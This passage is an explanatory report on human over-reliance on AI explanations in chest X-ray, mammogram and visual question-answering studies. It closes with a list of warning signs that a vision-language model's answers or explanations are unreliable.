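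*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) found significant over-reliance on written explanations among 85 healthcare practitioners examining chest X-rays with AI help. Adding saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, reduced this over-reliance. A kitchen assistant could mark where it detected the tomatoes, which would make a false "Yes" easier for the cook to notice.

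People can also follow bad advice that comes without a rationale. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which probably encouraged trust. A study of explanations therefore needs a group that receives only the answer, or researchers will blame the explanations for errors that the answer alone would have caused.

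#### Making the evidence easy to reach

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people used an AI system to check factual claims. They could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, and they overwhelmingly named these documents as their most useful source of information. Participants used the documents less often when the system also gave a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

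That last habit helps with a bad explanation but does little against a fluent one. A user is likely to check the photograph after reading that a cook has not tightened a screw because there are no gloves, but has much less reason to check after reading that the bottle is in the cabinet. A system could reduce this risk by showing the photograph next to the answers from the start, so that the user can check it without first becoming suspicious.

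### Warning signs

- **The questions would suit almost any task.** LLaVA asked about a shirt when the instruction was to paint a stone, and about protective gear when it was to tighten a screw.
- **Two answers cannot both be true.** The bottle of mustard was on the countertop and on the floor.
- **The decision depends on one object that nobody has confirmed.** LLaVA reported a bottle in a cabinet when the photograph contained neither.
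- **A firm decision follows a series of "Unsure" answers.** This happened with the bolt remover, although the decision was right.
- **The description fits a different answer.** InternVL chose the category for further imaging but described a normal breast.
- **The model stays confident without a valid image.** MedGemma gave its chosen category about 95 out of 100 whether or not it had a mammogram.
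- **The answer changes when only the options change.** MedGemma changed 77% of its BI-RADS answers in this test.
- **Readers feel more certain but do not judge better.** In the follow-up experiment on A-OKVQA, explanations cut "unsure" responses from 71% to 24%, while accuracy rose by only about two points.
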